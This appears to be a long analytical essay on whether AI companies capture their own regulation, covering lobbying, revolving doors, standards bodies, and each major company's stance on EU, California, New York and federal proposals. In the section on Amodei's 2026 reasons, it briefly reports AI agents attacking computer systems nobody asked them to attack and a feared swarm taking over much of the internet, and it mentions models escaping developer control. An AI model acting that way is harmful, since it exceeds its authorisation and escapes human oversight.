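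Tran and colleagues contrast these results with the industry's frequent calls for "evidence-based" policy. The contrast is fair, but a short list of sources can have an innocent explanation, since a developer describing how its own model behaved may have nothing published to cite. The study also did not assess the content of the websites, some of which may hold serious technical reports.

The study doesn't show whose comments changed a rule. Many of the 40 proposals and requests have not led to any regulation, so there was often no outcome to measure. Research on other subjects suggests that the best-documented comments don't necessarily have the most influence. Tran and colleagues cite Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love, who found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came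 with no change to the binding text.

### Deciding what the argument is about

Agenda-setting came up in more of Wei and colleagues' interviews than any other channel, but it is among the hardest to measure because, when it works best, nobody makes the proposals that companies would dislike. The experts described companies warning that regulation would let China win, or drawing attention away from police and military uses and toward chatbots and image generators. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics, where "it feels like you're just losing".

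Some of the experts worried that voluntary documents like Anthropic's safety framework would set the agenda for regulation, and California and New York have since passed laws that require the largest developers to publish such a framework. The states may have done this because publishing a framework is a sensible practice, and the laws also added duties and penalties. But a legislature that starts from what companies already do may never seriously consider requiring something different.

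Status gives executives an early advantage in these discussions. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy invited Sam Altman to say which rules to adopt. Shortly before, Altman had shown members of Congress what ChatGPT could do. When Senator Chuck Schumer held a closed meeting on AI regulation that September, 13 of the 22 reported guests were technology chief executives, according to Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories*. A year later, the White House met with five AI and cloud companies without any academics or civil society groups, though the meeting was about building infrastructure, which is mostly the companies' job.

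Being invited is not the same as getting your way. Altman asked that Senate committee for a licensing agency, and Congress never created one.

Journalists also tend to turn to the companies first. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of AI coverage in the New York Times, in which company representatives supplied 67% of the quotations and civil society 6%. But an article about a new product will naturally quote its maker, and quoting someone doesn't mean agreeing with them. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, both with experience as congressional staff, said the press can be "super anti-tech".

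### Moving between companies and government

Officials who join a company bring contacts and knowledge of how the government works. As France's minister for digital affairs, Cédric O had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. He then co-founded the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a change to the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it from some requirements. In the United States, a top aide to Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's meeting.

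Government officials also take jobs at AI companies, and some later return to government. Michael Kratsios worked on technology policy in Trump's first administration, then became an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. He returned in 2025 to run the White House science office. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the first global AI summit as Britain's prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. The body that reviewed former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for either company during his first two years out of office.

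Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases in their news articles, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four, an official held a stake in a company while in office. A stake is a more direct conflict of interest than a past job, because the official can profit as soon as a decision raises the company's value.

The best evidence on the effects of moves between government and industry comes from outside AI. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much as before, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. An official who hopes for a job at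 an AI company could be lenient in the same way, but the cases above don't show that anyone was.

The experts in Wei and colleagues' study disagreed about how much job moves between government and industry matter for AI. Several expected the problem to grow once there were rules to interpret, because companies would value the officials who wrote them. A complete ban on these moves would make it harder for government to hire people with technical experience, since few people outside the companies have trained a very large model.

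Some congressional offices have also had technical staff whose positions depended on industry money. The former staffer said that more technical expertise in an office sometimes makes "the most extreme" kinds of regulation less likely. That may be because the experts spot unworkable ideas or because they share the industry's assumptions, and probably both happen. Paying the same experts with public money would at least remove one reason for suspicion.

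### Paying for research

Academics need money and computing power, and AI companies have plenty of both. In 2023, companies released 51 notable machine-learning models and universities only 15, according to Stanford figures cited in Oxford Political Review. A researcher who wants to study the largest models often needs a company's permission or its computers, and may choose a project that the company will like.

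Companies can benefit without changing anyone's mind. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that a company can support people who already agree with it. Suppose 100 researchers each write one paper a year on AI policy, and half favour light rules while half favour strict ones. If company funding lets 20 of the researchers who favour light rules write two papers each, policymakers will see 70 papers for light rules and 50 for strict ones, even though every author is sincere.

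In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined whether ties to the tobacco industry were associated with the conclusions of 106 review articles on passive smoking. Among the reviews by authors with such ties, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. The studies by Wei and colleagues and by Birhane and colleagues show that ties to the AI industry are common, even among researchers who study AI ethics, but neither measures how far those ties affect what the researchers conclude.

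Sponsorship doesn't silence every critic. In June 2026, Birhane and colleagues criticized large technology companies at a leading conference on fairness and accountability that, by their own account, those companies sponsor.

### Writing Europe's technical standards

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, for example, but leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A joint committee of two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing those standards. Once the European Commission officially accepts a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. The people who write the standard therefore have a large say in what the law requires.

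The committee's work takes years, and members usually depend on their employers to pay for their time. A large company can easily afford this, but a small charity often can't. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies.

A majority of seats doesn't give the industry complete control. The companies have different interests, national standards bodies vote on the final text, and the Commission can reject it. But officials will find it hard to reject a document that took years to write, particularly if they lack the expertise to write a better one.

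Company influence could also explain why the standards came late, which gave the EU a reason to postpone its rules for high-risk AI. In early 2024, an expert at a European think tank suggested to Wei and colleagues that some companies might be deliberately slowing down the standards bodies. That is worth investigating, but one person's suspicion is far from proof that companies caused the delay. Writing standards for a technology that changes this quickly would be slow even if everyone involved wanted to finish quickly.

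### What only the companies know

The best defence of this contact is that regulators need knowledge that only the companies have. Outsiders can test a finished model, but they can't see how the company trained it, what went wrong in internal tests or which safeguards the company considered and dropped. The State Department apparently didn't know that an AI model had been filing visa applications until Anthropic reported it. A legislature that refused to listen to developers might write rules that are impossible to follow, or easy to follow without making anything safer. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

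Companies can use the same gap in knowledge to their advantage. Several of the experts complained that developers say little about what their training data contains, and one pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Even useful testimony can be selective. The former staffer recalled a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They mixed real expertise with points that suited the company, and a listener without that expertise would have trouble separating the two.

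AI companies' expertise is a much stronger reason to listen to their facts than to their recommendations. A developer knows better than anyone how often its model helped testers plan a cyberattack, but it has no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept or whether its competitors should have to pay for an audit. Governments can also get many of the facts by requiring incident reports or sending in their own evaluators, instead of depending on what a company's lobbyists choose to tell them.

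## What AI companies have asked for, law by law

AI companies have written letters, testified, and endorsed or opposed particular laws in public, leaving a record of what they asked for that lobbying reports don't provide. By late 2026 that record covers four years, enough to test some explanations of what the companies want.

A company may want rules that keep rivals out, which would be an attempt at entry-barrier capture. It may want to be left alone, and so resist or dilute rules, as in corrosive capture. Or its leaders may believe what they say about the danger of AI and want rules even when those rules hurt the company. The explanations predict different behaviour:

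| If the company... | Rules that mainly burden smaller rivals | Rules that mainly burden the company itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants entry barriers** | Supports them | Opposes them |
| **Wants freedom** | Supports them only if they cost it almost nothing | Opposes them |
| **Believes in the danger** | Supports them only if they reduce the danger | Supports them, if its competitors must comply too |

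The best evidence of sincere belief is therefore support for a costly rule that spares smaller rivals. Support for a cheap rule is much weaker evidence. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the three explanations equally likely, and a company endorses a cheap disclosure law. A company might do that 60% of the time if it wanted barriers, 40% if it wanted freedom (to head off something worse) and 90% if it believed in the danger. The probability of sincere belief would then rise from 33% to only 47%. If the company instead endorsed a costly law that exempted start-ups, and the three chances were 10%, 5% and 50%, the probability would rise to 77%. The numbers are invented to illustrate why the details of each law matter so much.

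### The EU AI Act

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper about the draft AI Act. Billy Perrigo obtained it through a freedom of information request and described it in Time in June 2023. OpenAI said officials had asked for its views. One proposed amendment would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. OpenAI objected that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Google and Microsoft also argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever uses a model for something risky. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the proposed wording but added separate duties for developers of "foundation models", the general-purpose models that other products are built on.

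Altman asked the US Senate to create a licensing agency on 16 May 2023. Eight days later, in London, he said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within two days. The contrast made people wonder whether Altman would support any rule that was close to becoming law, though a company can call for regulation in general and still object to a particular draft.

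Mistral was only a few months old when it began lobbying on the Act. Its co-founder and lobbyist, Cédric O, warned that the Act could kill the company. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the EU should regulate applications rather than models. He compared models to programming languages, which nobody regulates even though criminals write malware in them. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed letting developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had pressed their governments for lighter rules.

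They got part of what they wanted. The agreement of December 2023 kept binding duties for general-purpose models and added more for the largest, but it excused many open models from some of the paperwork. Two months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament were furious, because Mistral had presented itself as Europe's independent alternative to the American companies. The investment was small and doesn't prove that Mistral had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf.

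The desire for freedom from regulation explains this case best, since OpenAI and Mistral both pushed for weaker rules. If OpenAI had wanted entry barriers, it should have welcomed duties that Mistral, a new competitor, expected to be fatal. Mistral's complaint may still be right, because a rule can hurt small firms more even when large firms dislike it too.

The lobbying continued after the Act passed. In July 2025, Mensch joined dozens of European executives in asking the EU to postpone important parts of the Act for two years. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules, though this doesn't show that the request caused the delay. Also in July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

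### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill was the strictest any American legislature had passed for frontier developers. It would have required them to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

OpenAI opposed the bill. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Kwon wanted federal rules instead, partly so that the United States could lead in developing global standards. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, answered that Altman had often called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

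Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta, which released its models' weights for anyone to download, worried about liability for what other people did with them. Many start-ups objected too, although the bill exempted nearly all of them. Some built products on Meta's free models, and the bill would have hurt them if it had made Meta stop releasing those models.

In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company wanted the state to punish developers after a catastrophe if their safety plans had been inadequate, instead of enforcing particular practices beforehand. It also wanted to drop a proposed new state agency. Wiener accepted several of these changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding that Anthropic was not certain of this. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, also supported the bill. So did more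 than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies, most of which opposed the bill or had said nothing about it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

The behavior of OpenAI, Google and Meta again fits a desire for freedom. It is weaker evidence against the entry-barrier explanation than it might seem, because the bill exempted start-ups, so even a company that wanted barriers would have had little reason to support it. But such a company could have asked Wiener to extend the bill to smaller developers, whereas OpenAI asked for a federal law.

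Anthropic is harder to classify. Its amendments made enforcement lighter, as a company seeking freedom would want, but it then leaned towards supporting the bill, which would have exposed it to lawsuits and which its main competitors were trying to defeat. Of all the state bills, this one offers the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders believed the danger was real. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic already had a safety plan and would have spent less on complying than some rivals.

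### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their report to write a milder bill, SB 53. It required AI companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. An earlier version also required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote.

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing before one passed. OpenAI never endorsed the bill. In August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had urged Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction that still needed improvement.

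A company that wanted to avoid regulation might well accept SB 53, because the law mostly required large developers to publish what they already wrote. A company that believed in regulation would accept it as better than nothing, and one that wanted barriers to competitors would gain little from it because of the revenue threshold. Anthropic's endorsement therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

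OpenAI's request is more informative, since it would have let a company comply with California's rules by joining a voluntary scheme. Lehane presented this as a way to avoid inconsistent rules, which are a real problem for any company that operates in many places. But a company can leave a voluntary scheme more easily than it can escape a law, so the request looks more like an attempt to avoid binding rules than a sign that OpenAI believes in the danger.

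### New York's RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic took no official position that month, but Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, said publicly that he worried the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the bill, replied that it didn't apply to small companies. The AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta and IBM founded, lobbied against the bill.

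Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, but only after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite it. She had proposed replacing most of the text with language from California's law. The sponsors kept some stricter parts, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The rewrite removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90%. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and called for a federal law.

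These changes are the best American candidate for corrosive capture, because an actual law became weaker after industry lobbying. Proving capture would still require showing that the lobbying caused the change. Hochul could plausibly have made it to give companies the same rules in the two states. The harm to the public is also debatable. The ban would have given New York a way to prevent a catastrophe, but only if officials could tell which models were dangerous.

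The companies' support after the rewrite proves little, because by then they already had to obey California's law and New York's added only a few duties. Their silence or opposition in June, when the bill was stricter, is more revealing. It suggests that even Anthropic found some costs too high or some provisions badly designed.

### The turn of 2026

Many people inside the companies wanted more than disclosure. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary. In June, Anthropic had published its own framework for federal legislation. That same month, Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared politicians to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

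On 12 September Amodei went further and called for slower progress. He wanted outside evaluators inside each company first, then common safety standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

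Amodei gave two reasons for asking now. First, AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors. Second, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He said that in 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time.

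But Anthropic's competitive position had changed too. Karpf pointed out that the company was winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A company in the lead may like a slowdown because it preserves the lead. The timing fits both accounts, so it can't show which is right.

The kind of slowdown a company supports would be better evidence of whether it wants to protect its position. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If every developer stopped for three months, Anthropic would still be three months ahead. If only a company whose model advances the frontier had to stop, the rival would catch up. A company that wanted to protect its position should therefore ask for a pause that applies to every developer, and one that accepted a pause only at the frontier would be giving up some or all of its lead.

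### The draft bill that leaked

Five weeks after Amodei's September essay, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

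Safety advocates attacked the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it much weaker than the House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. These were the main complaints:

- Developers would choose and could pay their own evaluators, who would not need a licence or have to meet any set standard. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
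- To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone.
- The draft would override state laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but would not let the department set standards of its own, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

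Hashim praised the draft's provisions on company security and on AI systems that do AI research, but he concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the leak left Anthropic "on the defensive". Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, responded to the criticism, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of his reply. Cimino said that congressional staff had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, that the ideas in the September essay were too new to include, and that the thresholds for damage and deaths came from California law. He said a power to halt models needed protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody could ever use the power. Anthropic would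 also revise the language on state laws, which *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported as a concession to its critics.

Mowshowitz was not satisfied, because he wants the government to block a model immediately and let the company challenge the order afterwards. Going to court first may work for ordinary workplace hazards, but some AI accidents could be impossible to undo. He also thinks a company shouldn't open negotiations with a bill that falls so far short of what the company says is needed.

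The draft would have been a weak barrier to entry. Evaluators who certify themselves would be cheap to hire, and the government would have had little power to block any company's models, including a newcomer's. The draft fits a wish for freedom much better than a wish to keep out competitors, especially given the fear of arbitrary treatment after the export controls of June. Someone who sincerely feared AI might also not trust this administration with broad power to block models. But a company that put safety first would presumably still have asked for strict standards for evaluators, which carry much less risk of political abuse.

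### The appeals of late November and early December

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked for more than was in the October draft. He wanted a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. VandeHei and Allen add that he proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The October criticism may have pushed Anthropic towards this position, or the company may have been moving towards it already.

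Anthropic also accepted some delays that no law required. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (making it behave as its developers intend). As an experiment, when a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

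These sacrifices are better evidence of belief than an essay is. The 14-day wait gives rivals time to catch up, because it applies only when Anthropic advances the frontier. It is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, as one would expect from a company that thinks waiting is right but would lose too much by doing it alone. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic chose a wait too short to matter. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, so it had new investors to reassure about safety as well as growth.

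OpenAI's position is harder to test, because without a bill nobody can work out how much its proposal would burden the company. Its call for companies to prove their safeguards in advance is hard to reconcile with Altman's 2025 warning against government approval, though the incidents of 2026 may have changed his mind. Google's position was vaguer still, since Demis Hassabis endorsed only a principle. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation", which commits Microsoft to very little.

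Politics had also changed by then. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects this to improve the chances of an AI law. A company that expects strict rules has a reason to propose its own version first, even if it would rather have none. Its support for regulation in late 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that it believes in regulation than the same support would have been in 2024. Amodei's proposals don't seem to have won many allies so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described their reception outside Anthropic as "chilly".

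The table shows the main positions from 2022 to 2026. A dash means that the company took no prominent public position.

| Company | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | US federal limits (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Signed the 2025 code | Sought lighter enforcement, then leaned in favour | Endorsed | Undecided, then welcomed the weaker version | Wants audits, evaluators and a power to block |
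| **OpenAI** | Sought looser rules, signed the code | Opposed | Wanted voluntary schemes to count as compliance | Welcomed the weaker version | Wants shared limits on capability |
| **Google** | Wanted duties to fall on users of models, signed the code | Opposed | – | – | Hassabis backs a slower pace |
| **Meta** | Refused to sign the code | Opposed | Called it a step in the right direction | Its industry group opposed the bill | Zuckerberg reportedly opposes a national regulator |
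| **xAI** | Signed only the code's safety chapter | Musk supported | – | – | Musk backs a slower pace |
| **Mistral** | Opposed rules for models, signed the code | – | – | – | – |

Meta comes closest to fitting a single explanation, since it has mostly resisted binding rules. No company in the table has consistently asked for strict rules that smaller competitors must obey, the request that the entry-barrier explanation most directly predicts. Altman's licensing proposal was the nearest example, but even then he wanted to spare small companies.

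### What the critics object to

Critics of the 2026 proposals disagree about what is wrong with them. The conservative columnist Timothy Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because it suggests that an industry took over rules somebody else had made. In his view, big business created these rules and so already controls them. He calls the result "regulatory robbery".

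This is closer to Stigler's original theory than Carney's wording suggests, since Stigler thought industries usually acquired their own regulation. Under the two-part test, it makes no difference whether a company wrote a bad rule or bent one later. The accuracy of Carney's account still matters, though. Legislators and academic experts shaped SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed the result. Carney's charge fits the October draft that Anthropic wrote and the White House accord that Zuckerberg reportedly drafted much better, but both would leave the companies fairly free.

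In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Timothy Noah (2026) argues for regulation from the left. He calls Trump "a fool" for saying none is necessary, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. He avoids the common mistake of treating a company's support for regulation as a reason to have none. Rejecting every rule that a company likes would also be a mistake, because Anthropic could then block a law by endorsing it.

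Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, objected to people close to Anthropic and OpenAI paying for outside groups that campaign for stricter rules, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, which relays a Reuters report. "We don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy," he said. Lonsdale says he is proud of his investment in Anthropic, and he would profit if regulation protected the company from competition. That makes his warning more credible than a rival's. But his investment firm also backs many younger technology companies, which might have to pay to comply with new rules, so he isn't arguing purely against his own interests.

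The companies mainly reply that they want to spare small firms. When David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that damaged start-ups, Amodei answered that SB 53 spares companies below its revenue threshold. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. According to an article in Lawfare, Amodei also often says that regulation should reduce the hurdles for companies not at the frontier.

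That is a good answer about start-ups that buy access to Claude, Anthropic's model. It is weaker for the few that want to build a competing frontier model, because a supplier can value its customers and still not want them to become rivals. The revenue exemption also protects those few, but only until their revenue exceeds the limit.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company and a sincere campaigner can want the same rule. Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the Federal Trade Commission, named this situation "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Parts of the American South banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers could quietly give those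 politicians money.

Yandle noticed that the two groups could agree on a rule's goal while the commercial group shaped its form. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, effectively requiring new coal power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air. Mining interests in the East, where much of the coal was high in sulphur, wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner western coal. A simple limit on pollution would have been cheaper, but it would not have protected the eastern mines.

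The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in June 2023. In his version, the Baptists are people who fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and free models. His own firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, so it also had money at stake.

A rule can be good even if some of its supporters stand to profit from it, so it makes sense to look for provisions that serve their profits but aren't needed to reduce the danger, like the requirement to scrub coal that was already clean. In an AI law, these might include a right for existing developers to object to new ones, or an approved list of auditors whom only existing developers can afford.

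The theory also suggests watching for when the two groups split. They split over Anthropic's October draft, when safety advocates who had been on the company's side turned against it because they thought the draft was too lenient. Bootleggers want a strict rule that catches their competitors, so Anthropic was looking after its own interests in a different way from the one Andreessen described.

### When the accusation is the tactic

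A company can also try to defeat a regulation by calling it regulatory capture. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Meta released its models' weights openly, so rules against open weights would have hurt it. LeCun had defended open research for many years and may well have been sincere, but the accusation also served Meta's interests.

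Accusations of regulatory capture are easy to make. A large company or a wealthy investor can use them to speak for small firms, and they appeal to voters on both the left and the right who distrust big business. Anyone who discounts Amodei's support for a rule because of Anthropic's interests should therefore also discount the opposition of Meta or Andreessen Horowitz because of theirs.

Someone worried about start-ups should object less to a law that exempts them. In his 2025 attack, Sacks did not mention that SB 53 exempts start-ups, which suggests that protecting them was not his only concern. His objection to Amodei's November plan is harder to dismiss, because Amodei has published principles rather than a bill, and a badly drafted definition could cover a small company that adapts a large model for its customers.

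Nobody has shown that accusations of capture have defeated an AI law. Opponents of SB 1047 warned that it would severely harm small developers, but Newsom said he vetoed it because it focused too little on smaller models. Private lobbying may have mattered more than any public argument.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety in a similar way. They find that technologies companies present as protecting the public can also help those companies avoid or change regulation. A company might train a model on synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records, and then argue that privacy law no longer applies because the data don't describe real people. Or it might develop its own safety tests and persuade officials to adopt them instead of writing their own rules.

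Yew and Judge analyse how this can work but don't measure how often companies intend it. A safety test can be useful and still help its author avoid stricter rules. But counting the laws that companies supported and opposed would miss what Yew and Judge describe. OpenAI's request to California and Anthropic's October draft both endorsed testing, and both would have reduced the government's power to decide what the tests must show. A company's support for testing is weaker evidence of whether it wants oversight than its positions on who may set the standard, who can replace a lenient tester, and what happens to a model that fails.

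## Zero-sum politics at home: threatened trades, parties and election money

AI regulation can fail the public even when no AI company controls it. Lawyers, truck drivers, state officials and party leaders also gain or lose from the rules, and any of these groups may get a rule that harms everyone else more than it benefits that group. People accept such rules more easily if they believe politics is zero-sum.

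### Who thinks in zero-sum terms

The economists Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva measured this belief in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences* (2023). They surveyed about 20,000 people in the United States on how far they agreed that one group's gains usually come at another's expense. The questions covered ethnic groups, immigrants and citizens, trading countries, and richer and poorer people. People who saw one of these relationships as zero-sum tended to see the others that way too, so the economists combined the answers into a single score.

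People with high scores were more likely to support redistribution and affirmative action, mostly left-wing causes, but also stricter limits on immigration, a mostly right-wing one. The same logic supports each view. If the rich got rich at other people's expense, taxing them returns what they took, and if immigrants gain at citizens' expense, keeping immigrants out protects citizens. Democrats scored slightly higher than Republicans on average, but scores varied widely within each party.

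Younger people also scored higher. People whose parents and grandparents had moved up economically, or had immigrated, were less zero-sum, while descendants of enslaved people were more so. Data from other countries suggest that people who grew up during slow economic growth are more zero-sum as adults. These are correlations, but it makes sense that people who rarely saw everyone gain at once would not expect it.

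The survey didn't ask about AI, but a zero-sum thinker might well favour rules that protect jobs from it, believing that whatever an AI company earns comes out of a worker's pay. That is sometimes true, as when a driverless taxi picks up a passenger and a human driver loses the fare. But the passenger may get a cheaper or safer ride, so a rule that protects the driver can harm passengers more than it helps the driver.

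### Rules that require a human

Ball objects to a central AI regulator partly because it would give lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies a single place to obtain protection from AI. These groups are well organised and have a lot to lose. If one agency decided which models were safe, a bar association could try to persuade it that no model can safely give legal advice. That would be entry-barrier capture, with lawyers as the incumbents and AI companies as the entrants.

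Suppose an AI system could write a simple will for $50, but the law requires a lawyer, who charges $600 for work that takes $400 worth of her time. If 400,000 people a year still buy a will, together they pay $220 million more than they would for wills written by AI. Only $80 million of that is profit for lawyers, and the other $140 million is the extra cost of having a person do the work. People who go without a will because of the price also lose out. The rule could still be worth having if lawyers make fewer mistakes. If a failed will costs a family $50,000, a lawyer is worth the extra $550 when she lowers the chance of failure by more than 1.1 percentage points.

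Several trades have already sought rules that require a human:

| Trade | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Therapists** | AI may not provide therapy in place of a licensed professional | Illinois passed it in 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
| **Doctors** | A health insurer may not let AI alone decide that care is medically unnecessary | California passed it in 2024; the state's medical association sponsored the bill |
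| **Teachers** | Every community college course must have a qualified human instructor | California passed it in 2024 |
| **Truck drivers** | Heavy driverless trucks must carry a trained human | California's legislature passed it in 2023 and 2024; Governor Newsom vetoed it both times |
| **Train crews** | Most trains must have at least two crew members | The federal railway regulator adopted it in 2024 |

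Only the train rule came from a national regulator. The others came from state legislatures, so a trade can get protection without a national regulator. Media companies have mostly used the courts, suing AI developers for copying their work.

State boards can be even more open to capture than national agencies, because members of the trade they regulate often run them. In North Carolina, practising dentists held six of the eight seats on the state dental board. After other businesses began whitening teeth at lower prices, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board could not claim the state's immunity from antitrust law unless the state actively supervised it.

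Ball's argument is stronger if it is about how widely a single victory applies. Illinois's law on therapy does not affect patients in Texas, and if patients in Texas do better, Illinois can change its law. A national agency's rule would apply in both states, leaving no state for comparison.

The train rule also shows how much a central agency's decisions can depend on who controls it. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed requiring two-person crews, although it admitted that it had no reliable data showing they were safer. During Trump's first term it dropped the proposal and tried to stop states from requiring two people. A court threw out that decision in 2021, and under Biden the agency adopted the requirement. Unions and railways each got what they wanted when the party closer to them held the White House.

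The danger also depends on what the agency may regulate. Lawyers and teachers would have little to gain from an agency that dealt only with catastrophic risks from the largest models, but both would have something to gain from one that licensed every use of AI.

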